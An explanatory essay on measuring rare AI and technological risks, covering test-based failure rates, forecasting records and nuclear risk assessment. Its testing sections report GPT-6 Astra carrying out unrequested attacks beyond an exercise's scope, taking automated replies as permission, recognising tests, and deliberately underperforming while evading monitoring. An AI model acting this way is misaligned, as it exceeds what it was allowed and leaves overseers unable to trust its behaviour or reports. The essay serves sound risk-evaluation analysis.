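An estimate ten times too low gets a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty. The methods often gave zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu (2026) object in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this adjustment uses the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice.

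Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite when the estimate is zero and lets the user decide how much more heavily to penalize underestimates than overestimates. They also tested a new method that reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For instance, a one in a million event can be split into six stages, each with a one in ten chance given the stage before. When underestimates and overestimates were penalized about equally, this method beat the strongest earlier one on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, Wu and Hilton's recombination method could score better because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to rule out a catastrophe might therefore reasonably choose the recombination method, even though it is less accurate.

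Importance sampling performed best, but it depends on finding at least one input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give an example where the probability is easy to estimate without such an input. The function SHA-256 scrambles any input into a string of 256 ones and zeros. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, but if we treat the output as random, the chance of getting that string is one in 2²⁵⁶.

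Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* applies similar reasoning to an AI system. In one illustration, an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are all active, and each is active for one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is 10⁻⁴⁰. But that probability could instead be one in a million, with each feature still active for only one input in 100. The Center acknowledges that its methods have not yet outperformed importance sampling, and that nobody knows how to build the catastrophe detector that these estimates require.

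### What a 29.2% failure rate means

The clearest measured rates for current AI systems come from repeated trials. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran it in simulated cybersecurity exercises. In 29.2% of runs, Astra carried out a complete, unrequested attack on software outside the exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the still older GPT-5.5.

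The margin of error depends on the number of runs. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the smallest number that gives both percentages, Astra attacked in 14 runs and Sol in three. The 95% intervals would then be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol, so the difference would probably be real. But GPT-5.5's true rate could be as high as 6% even with no attacks in 48 runs, so we couldn't conclude that it was safer than Sol.

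The 29.2% is good evidence that Astra will sometimes take serious harmful actions without being asked, at least under conditions like AISI's. Those conditions made such actions more likely, partly because AISI had switched off the filters meant to block them. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the model also began with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

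To turn the 29.2% into an accident rate, we would need to know how often real tasks resemble the exercise and how often safeguards fail. As a hypothetical example, if one task in 100,000 resembled the exercise and safeguards missed 1% of the attacks, about three attacks would get past the safeguards in 100 million tasks. If one task in 1,000 resembled it and safeguards missed half the attacks, nearly 15,000 would.

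The behaviour can also occur outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a separate cybersecurity test with access to the open internet, in which AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. But because this was still a test, with some safety filters off, it doesn't show how often agents would act this way in ordinary use.

### Why use can differ from the test

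A failure rate is an average over a particular mix of inputs, and a different mix can change it greatly. Suppose a chatbot fails on one in 1,000 requests of an unusual kind and on one in a million of all others. If one test prompt in 1,000 is of the unusual kind, the measured rate will be about two in a million. If 5% of real requests are of that kind, the rate in use will be about 51 in a million, although the chatbot hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and real requests come from the same mix. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to a model's defences and that people find new uses for more capable models.

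Failures can also be correlated, which weakens both the test and the forecast. A developer might reach 10,000 trials by running 100 prompts 100 times each. If the prompt largely determines whether the system fails, this is closer to 100 independent trials, and seeing no failures would still be consistent with about 3% of similar prompts causing them.

Once people use the system, millions of conversations may depend on the same model, so one newly discovered trick can work in all of them. If a system causes one harmful incident a year on average and the incidents are independent, there is about a 63% chance of at least one in a given year. If they come in batches of 100, with the same average, the chance is only about 1%, but a year with any incidents would have at least 100.

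Tests can also differ from real use in their safeguards. A test without filters will usually overstate how often harm gets through in normal use, but it may be closer to what happens when a criminal defeats the filters or someone steals the model. Other test conditions can make the result too high or too low. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of a simulated company network in every completed run, this time because the testers had asked them to. No security team was responding, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than intended. But AISI thinks that a larger budget, better tools or a human helper could have improved the models' performance. The 100% success rate therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on what attackers could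 do to real companies.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently if it recognises a test, an ability that researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of them. Then only about 100 of 10,000 trials without harm are evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and the upper bound on the rate of harm rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100. Running more tests of the same kind would help much less than making the tests harder to recognise.

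Awareness of the simulation could also raise the measured rate, if a model takes more liberties because it thinks nothing is real. AISI considers this awareness the main limitation of its Astra result. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified some attacks by saying they were not dangerous. This might be an example of a model taking such liberties, although a model could say the same about a real attack.

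The problem of AI systems recognizing tests seems to be getting worse. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Hiding the test is also difficult. AISI once placed an AI agent in an isolated environment and tried to conceal who was running it, but the agent identified AISI by name.

Testers often look for awareness of being tested in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, but a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in this reasoning. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately perform badly without being caught.

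### Comparing versions and limiting a single step

Developers can reply that a test doesn't have to match real use to be informative, because many of its flaws affect both versions of a model when they face the same prompts under the same conditions. OpenAI warns that error rates on its hardest safety tests do not represent ordinary traffic, and offers them mainly for comparing models. For example, resistance to instructions hidden in documents and web pages rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold.

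A risk modeller could apply that improvement to the invoice example from the last section. The share of fake invoices that succeed through hidden instructions would fall from 2% to about 0.1%. But the share that the company pays would fall only from 0.6% to 0.41%, because the AI system would still fail to detect another 4% of fake invoices.

However, a comparison applies only to the kind of situation tested. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites an OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. AISI's simulations ranked the two models in the opposite order. Both results could be correct if Astra is better at respecting a clearly stated target but more likely to attack when it finds a different kind of opportunity. Anyone choosing between the models would need to know which test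 was closer to their own situation.

Evaluation awareness can make the more dangerous of two models look safer, even when the test covers the right situation. Suppose an old model recognises half of its tests and fails 1% of the time when it doesn't recognise one. A new model recognises 90% of its tests and fails 2% of the time when it doesn't. If neither model fails when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is 0.5% for the old model and 0.2% for the new one.

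Measured rates can also set an upper limit on one step in a larger risk model. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to at most 3 in 10,000 requests, and a certain harm can happen only after such an answer, then at most 3 in 10,000 requests can lead to that harm, however likely the later steps are. This helps most when experts disagree about those steps. The limit covers only harm that follows from a dangerous answer, and it holds only if the chatbot gives such answers no more often in real use than in the test.

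Developers can check an estimate based on tests by measuring failures after release. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability (the chance that a given request produces the failure) among real requests, which could warn a developer that a failure is becoming likely before anyone has seen one. Using real requests removes much of the mismatch with test prompts, although people's requests will keep changing. Because these measurements come only after release, they are little help in deciding whether to release a system whose first serious failure would be a catastrophe.

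## How accurate have forecasts been, and do they show whose risk estimates to believe?

We can judge people's risk estimates by how accurate their earlier forecasts were. If the people who worry most about AI had also predicted its progress best, that would be some reason to prefer their estimates of catastrophe to the sceptics'. But few forecasts about AI can be checked yet, and nearly all of those are about what AI can do rather than the harm it causes.

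### The tournament's first results

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which experts and superforecasters disagreed so widely about extinction, also asked about nearer events. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had an answer, counting each date in a question separately. Those 38 covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, AI progress surprised both groups, the superforecasters more than the experts. The table gives the probability each group assigned in 2022 to what then happened.

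| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts ÷ superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
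| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 2.5 |

The same advances in language models probably produced all four results, so it is safer to treat them as something like a single result, which favours the experts by a factor of two to four. Multiplying the four ratios would imply that the experts had given the whole set about 65 times as much probability as the superforecasters had, but that calculation is valid only if the results were independent.

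Even that advantage doesn't carry over directly to forecasts of extinction. The follow-up survey about artificial general intelligence (AGI) suggested that a superforecaster could admit to having underrated AI progress and still disagree with the experts about the risk.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, but the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. The experts in both fields had expected faster change than the superforecasters, so they were more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have seen something that the superforecasters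 missed. Or they may have been as optimistic about their own field as the climate experts were about theirs, and come closer only because AI happened to move fast in those years.

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked around the bottom 3% of the tournament. But individual participants did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The no-change formula did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen. It would have failed badly on the questions about AI tests.

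Group medians were more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, because people's separate mistakes partly cancel. Weak evidence suggests that the medians beat the no-change formula, but they did not beat the trend. Taking a median can't correct a mistake that nearly everyone makes, and both groups expected too little from AI.

The Institute then divided participants into quarters by short-run accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, which means that participants who were more worried about the long run had been about as accurate in the short run as those who were less worried.

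### How much of a good record is luck?

Thirty-eight questions are too few to tell us much about individual forecasters. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) uses simulations to show that even 100 questions are often not enough to identify the best ones. We can see why in a simple case where every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% each time and gets a Brier score of exactly 0.25 on every question. Someone who randomly says either 40% or 60% has a worse expected score, but her actual score depends on luck. Over 100 questions, she beats the perfect forecaster if she leans the right way on at least 56, which happens about 14% of the time. If 20 such people enter, there is about a 95% chance that at least one beats the perfect forecaster.

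Repeated success is better evidence of skill than a single win. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* cites a finding that superforecasters stayed accurate for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions, which would be hard to explain by luck. Nobody has a forecasting record that long on AI risk.

Luck can also hide a real correlation. Suppose that more accurate forecasters tend to give lower estimates of AI risk, with a correlation of −0.3, but that skill accounts for only a fifth of the variation in scores on 38 questions. The correlation with the measured scores would then be about −0.13, and a study of 169 people would miss a correlation that small more often than not. So skill and beliefs about risk may still be related despite the XPT result, but we can't yet use the scores to choose between the worried and the unworried participants.

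More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. The result will favour the experts by nine to one if he does, but the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to one if he doesn't.

### Predicting scores, ratings and revenue

Forecasters seem better at predicting AI's test scores than what those scores lead to. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress in 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their answers with the results. Three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction.

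| What they forecast for 2025 | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
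| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and the largest error was on hacking. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny. The forecasts of AI's effects on the world were worse. Although this group expected very fast progress, it predicted only about half of the actual revenue and three times the actual level of public concern.

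Some participants also gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the answer. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it. For revenue, only 58% did, so participants' revenue forecasts were overconfident as well as wrong. Participants who expected machines to surpass people at every task by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

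The survey questions that came closest to being about danger were whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of the risk from its own models. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting on their own, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Together these forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time, though three questions are too few to conclude much. A fourth question, on persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

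A newer series of surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), should eventually provide a longer record. In late 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best AI system to score 14% on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% after the survey closed. The 2026 forecast was therefore already too low, and AI had met the 2030 forecast almost five years early. The error looks smaller if we count problems. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 33% means solving five, and that earlier models had already solved three between them.

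All of these questions are about capabilities, commercial success or opinion. OpenAI's ratings describe what a model might enable, and they can rise without anyone being hurt. Neither the AI Digest survey nor the XPT's 38 resolved questions included a count of thefts, injuries or deaths caused by AI, although forecasts of such incidents would test risk estimates much more directly. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. Forecasting records also grow slowly. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) covers 111 questions about AI progress that Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, only 69 of which had a clear answer by June 2023.

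### A virology test and an epidemic

Biology provides the best comparison between a forecast of capability and a forecast of harm. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%. The experts then answered again, assuming that AI had reached various levels of ability by early 2026. Their median estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

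Most participants thought AI would not reach this level until after 2030. The Institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then gave the test to OpenAI's o3 and found that it had already reached that level by April 2025.

The experts were therefore wrong by about five years about when AI would gain the capability, but that doesn't show whether they were right about the epidemic. Suppose an expert gave both median answers, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passed the test. To be consistent, she must have thought AI had at most a 20% chance of passing, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. When she learns that AI has passed, she should raise her estimate to 1.5%, unless she has also learned something that lowers it.

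People may not make this fivefold adjustment in practice. Some months after the o3 result, the Institute asked another group of experts and superforecasters almost the same question about 2028, and their median answer was again 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because the samples differed and the new question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. But if everyone had made the adjustment, it should have shown in the median. Perhaps many of the second group had not heard about the test or did not think it mattered. A capability may also seem more alarming when people imagine it than after it has arrived and nothing terrible has happened.

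The estimates also depended heavily on what else the experts assumed. The median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from bypassing their models' restrictions and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. If no epidemic came, an expert who had said 1.25% could credit new safeguards, and it would be hard to know whether they had worked or the estimate had been too high.

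We won't learn quickly from experience whether 0.3% or 1.5% is closer to the truth. An epidemic in 2028 would favour the higher estimate by five to one. If the yearly risk stayed constant, we would need about 250 years without an epidemic to favour the lower estimate by 20 to one.

### Forecasting a laboratory trial

A high score on a virology test does not show that an AI system can help a beginner do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such help. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt five tasks that resemble the work of making a virus. About half could use the internet but not language models. The rest could use both, with the models' safety filters switched off.

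Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict these results before they were available (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The last column of the table shows the median forecast with AI divided by the median forecast without it.

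| | Success with internet only | Success with internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters came closest to both success rates and the virologists were furthest away, perhaps because people who do this work every day forget how hard it is to learn. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

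The ranking also depends on which number we need. The cybercrime models multiply a baseline by the uplift from AI, so in a model of that kind the ratio of success with AI to success without it matters as much as the success rates. The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, and the superforecasters expected AI to double it. So few people finished the tasks that the trial's 95% interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, includes both forecasts.

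Hong and colleagues later pooled the results of all five tasks for a more precise estimate. They put the ratio at about 1.3 for the core tasks and 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) for a typical task. This is closer to the virologists' ratio than to the superforecasters', but the interval includes both, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. People with AI also tended to get further, with a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.

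The participants' experience suggests why good test scores did not lead to more success. The models gave useful instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes when they had to work out genetic sequences and choose materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make beginners several times more successful, but it provides little evidence about later models or people with laboratory training.

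Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. Learning only about the first mistake would probably lead someone to raise their estimate of biological risk, and learning only about the second would probably lead them to lower it. A good record of predicting benchmark scores is therefore a poor guide to how well someone will predict harm.

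After learning the results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters lowered their median estimate for a large outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered the second survey, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. This group's lower estimates are only slight evidence that the risk is low, because the middle half of everyone's original answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

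The forecasters did think a different result would matter. If a future trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7%. They expected a repeat of the trial to find a success rate with AI of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Repeating it would therefore test their predictions about AI's usefulness in a laboratory again, and they could learn from the result long before anyone could score the outbreak forecast.

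### Can a track record expose exaggerated risks?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a track record can't show that a forecaster overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The accurate forecaster always reports the true probability, while the cautious one never goes below 1%, even for a one in a million event. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of 100 million questions to give the accurate forecaster a 95% chance of having the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the Brier score.

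The number is so large mainly because the forecasters answer different questions. One of them may get easier questions, which can outweigh the small penalty from the 1% floor. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events with a true probability below 1%.

We can calculate how many of these unlikely events are needed. Call the floor *e*, which is 0.01 here, and let *p* be the true probability of an event below it. The cautious forecaster's expected extra penalty under the logarithmic score is

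*p* ln(*p*/*e*) + (1 − *p*) ln[(1 − *p*)/(1 − *e*)].

If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1%, this averages about *e*/4, or 0.0025 per question. The variance of the difference between the two scores is also about *e*/4. After *n* questions, the accurate forecaster is ahead by *ne*/4 on average, with a standard deviation of √(*ne*/4). On a normal curve, she has a 95% chance of being ahead when her average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, which gives

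*n* = 1.645² × 4/*e* ≈ 1,100.

(The exact number is closer to 1,400, because the normal curve fits only roughly when so few of the events happen.) In Narayanan and Kapoor's full mix of questions, only one in 100 is about an event with a probability below 1%, so the total is about 110,000. That is still far more than any forecaster will answer, but almost a thousand times smaller than their figure. A tournament that asked only about unlikely events would need only the 1,100.

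Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to events that really have a one in a million chance. If 300 such events are independent and none happens, the evidence favours one in a million over 1% by about 20 to one.

Extinction forecasts remain difficult to check because there are few independent, similar questions to ask. Three hundred questions about ways AI might kill everyone would not be independent, because most of the answers depend on whether somebody builds very powerful AI and whether people can control it. Questions about coups, plane crashes and bank failures would be more independent, but a forecaster could do well on all of them and still overestimate the danger from AI. Checking a yearly extinction estimate of 1% against 300 separate years would take too long. Karger and colleagues call good short-run stand-ins for long-run outcomes "elusive".

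Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that forecasters have a reason to exaggerate, because the logarithmic score punishes underestimates so heavily that a forecaster who is unsure should report the higher end of her range. In fact, she gets her best expected score by reporting the mean of the range. If she thinks the true probability is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million, the mean is about 0.5%. As they acknowledge in a footnote, the mean can be much higher than her median, which may be closer to what we would ordinarily call her belief. But the mean is also the fair price for a bet on the event, so reporting it is not an exaggeration.

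### Paying people to predict one another

The XPT's reciprocal scoring paid people for guessing one another's forecasts, and this could produce honest estimates. Suppose two teams of skilled forecasters can't communicate, and the organisers pay each team according to how close it gets to the other's median. A team that knows nothing special about the other may reasonably expect it to work hard and get close to the truth. That gives the first team a reason to look for the truth too.

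Reciprocal scoring has worked in some cases where researchers could test it. Narayanan and Kapoor note that its forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies were as good as those from ordinary scoring. But it depends on the assumptions that more effort brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to predict each other.

Both assumptions are doubtful for forecasts of extinction. There may be too little evidence for extra effort to help much, and the XPT's published medians now give forecasters an easier way to guess the other team's answer. Suppose a forecaster in a new tournament believes the risk is 5% but expects the other team to start from the superforecasters' old median of 0.38%. She will probably earn more by answering close to 0.38%. If everyone reasons this way, the forecasts will converge even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

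Skill at predicting other people's answers may also have little to do with knowledge of the subject. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey about computer systems that might have experiences, tested whether participants' accuracy in predicting one another's answers correlated with their own answers to other questions. Four of about 50 correlations were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce two or three. Good predictors may simply have worked out what kinds of people were in the sample, according to the survey's discussion.

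Readers can also mistake a prediction of opinion for a probability. One LEAP question asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario best matched the state of AI. The average expert's answer was 23%. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute first reported this figure as a probability and changed the wording after a reader objected. A panellist who is certain that progress will be moderate might still expect 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid.

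## How well did calculated risks match accidents in nuclear power and spaceflight?

The record of AI harms is too short to test the probabilities people have calculated for them, but nuclear power and spaceflight have long enough records. By the end of 2012 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year), and the Space Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Engineers in both fields used probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to calculate the risk of accidents, so we can compare their calculations with what happened.

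### The Reactor Safety Study

In the first decades of nuclear power, engineers judged safety without probabilities. They chose the accidents that a plant had to withstand, designed it conservatively and added several layers of protection, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, told Congress that it was studying the risk of accidents. Some officials wanted the study to prove that reactors were safe, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over regulation in 1975.

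Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of the Commission led the work, which took three years and cost $3 million. Their 1975 report, WASH-1400, used fault trees and event trees to estimate the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts. The estimate was one in 20,000 per reactor-year. In a press release, the NRC praised the report and told the public that a person living near a nuclear plant had a one in five billion chance per year of a fatal injury from a reactor accident.

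Critics attacked the calculations, and in 1977 the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review them. Lewis said in an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that his group had no reason to think Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure it had greatly understated the uncertainty. The team often had too little data, could not quantify failures that share a cause, and used some questionable statistics. The nuclear industry's research institute disagreed about the size of the possible error. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the estimates could be too low by a factor of less than four, and were more likely too high.

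The NRC agreed with Lewis. Its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement in which the NRC withdrew any endorsement of WASH-1400's executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall accident risk as reliable. But the NRC also supported wider use of PRA. Its staff could still use the method to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not to estimate a subsystem's absolute failure rate without adequate data.

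Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. WASH-1400 had identified small coolant leaks and operator mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to this one. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered PRA important for licensing and for designing new reactors. The accident restored confidence in the method, but it hardly confirmed the estimate of one in 20,000, which implied that a meltdown so early in the history of nuclear power was unlikely.

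### Counting the meltdowns

To compare the estimate with experience, we have to decide which accidents to count. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) counts three: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) adds smaller meltdowns at Saint-Laurent in France (1969 and 1980) and Greifswald in East Germany (1989). It also counts Fukushima as three accidents, because three reactors melted down there and the total years of operation included each reactor's years separately.

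| Accidents counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Ratio to WASH-1400 | Chance of at least this many if WASH-1400 was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 5,000 | 4 | 4% |
| The same plus three smaller meltdowns | 6 | 1 in 2,541 | 8 | 1 in 7,000 |
| All six, with Fukushima's reactors counted separately | 8 | 1 in 1,906 | 10 | 1 in 700,000 |

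The last column uses the Poisson distribution, a standard formula for rare, independent events. At one in 20,000, we should expect 0.75 accidents in 15,000 reactor-years, and the chance of three or more is

1 − e^(−0.75) × (1 + 0.75 + 0.75²/2) ≈ 4%.

We shouldn't take the 1 in 700,000 figure seriously, because it treats the three Fukushima meltdowns as independent when one tsunami caused them all. But even the count most favorable to the risk estimate suggests that the estimate was too low.

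Rose and Sweeting give another estimate, of one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. They had to use lists compiled by a newspaper and an energy researcher because the International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list of accidents.

The comparison also depends on which reactors are counted. WASH-1400 estimated the risk for American plants, and of the accidents counted here, only Three Mile Island was American. If American plants had run for about 4,000 reactor-years by 2012 (a hundred reactors for forty years), the estimate of one in 20,000 per reactor-year implied an 18% chance of at least one meltdown. The American record alone is therefore weak evidence against the estimate.

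The estimated accident rate also depends on the period. Benjamin and colleagues note that Three Mile Island and Chernobyl both happened within the world's first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one in 2,000. The third accident they count was the only one in the next 11,000. The drop may reflect learning, but it could also be chance. If the risk had never changed, there would still be about an 18% chance that at least two of the three accidents fell in the early period. Rose and Sweeting found little or no learning, depending on which list of accidents they used. Fewer accidents would not necessarily mean less damage. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2015) finds that nuclear accidents have become rarer but more severe.

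Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the true risk in 1975 was four to ten times what Rasmussen's team calculated. That is a serious error for a regulator deciding whether reactors are safe enough.

Reactor builders have since published much lower figures. Areva calculated a core-damage frequency of about one in 1.4 million reactor-years for its EPR design, and Westinghouse calculated one in two million for its AP1000. India's nuclear operator gave one in ten million for the Russian-designed reactors at Kudankulam. From the accident record, Raju calculates a probability below 10⁻²³ that the true rate was one in ten million or lower, even counting Fukushima as a single accident.

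That result is an average over past reactors, though, and the builders' figures are for new designs. Raju accounts for this by assuming that safety improves exponentially over time, and still finds it virtually impossible to reconcile the figures with the record. A particular new design could be as safe as its builders calculate, but operating experience could not show that in any useful time. By the rule of three from the section on testing, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one accident in 1.4 million reactor-years would take about 4.2 million reactor-years without an accident. Four hundred reactors would need more than 10,000 years to accumulate that much operation.

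### Shared causes and convenient exceptions

Calculated risks can be too low if they assume that parts fail independently, as with the two pumps in the first section. Raju describes a 1966 calculation in which General Electric gave each of a reactor's three main subsystems a one in 100 chance of failing in a year, then multiplied these to get a one in a million chance of a catastrophe. At Fukushima, the tsunami disabled 12 of the 13 backup generators at once. If each generator had a 10% chance of failing in a given year and they failed independently, the chance of losing 12 in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

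Modern PRAs do include shared causes of failure, earthquakes and floods. Westinghouse considered floods, extreme winds and earthquakes and concluded that they added little to the AP1000's risk. But such a conclusion is only as reliable as the estimate of how often an extreme earthquake or flood will strike the site, and Raju thinks this frequency is known only crudely.

The NRC's staff answered the critics after Fukushima. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) argue that a worldwide accident rate is usually the wrong number for a regulator. Such a rate doesn't account for a plant's design or location, and PRAs have shown that the most important accident scenarios vary greatly from one plant to another. An owner also can't use it to work out how much another backup generator would reduce the risk. These are good reasons to keep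 doing PRAs, but they don't show that PRA totals are accurate. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the accidents in question are too rare for anyone to check the models against accident statistics.

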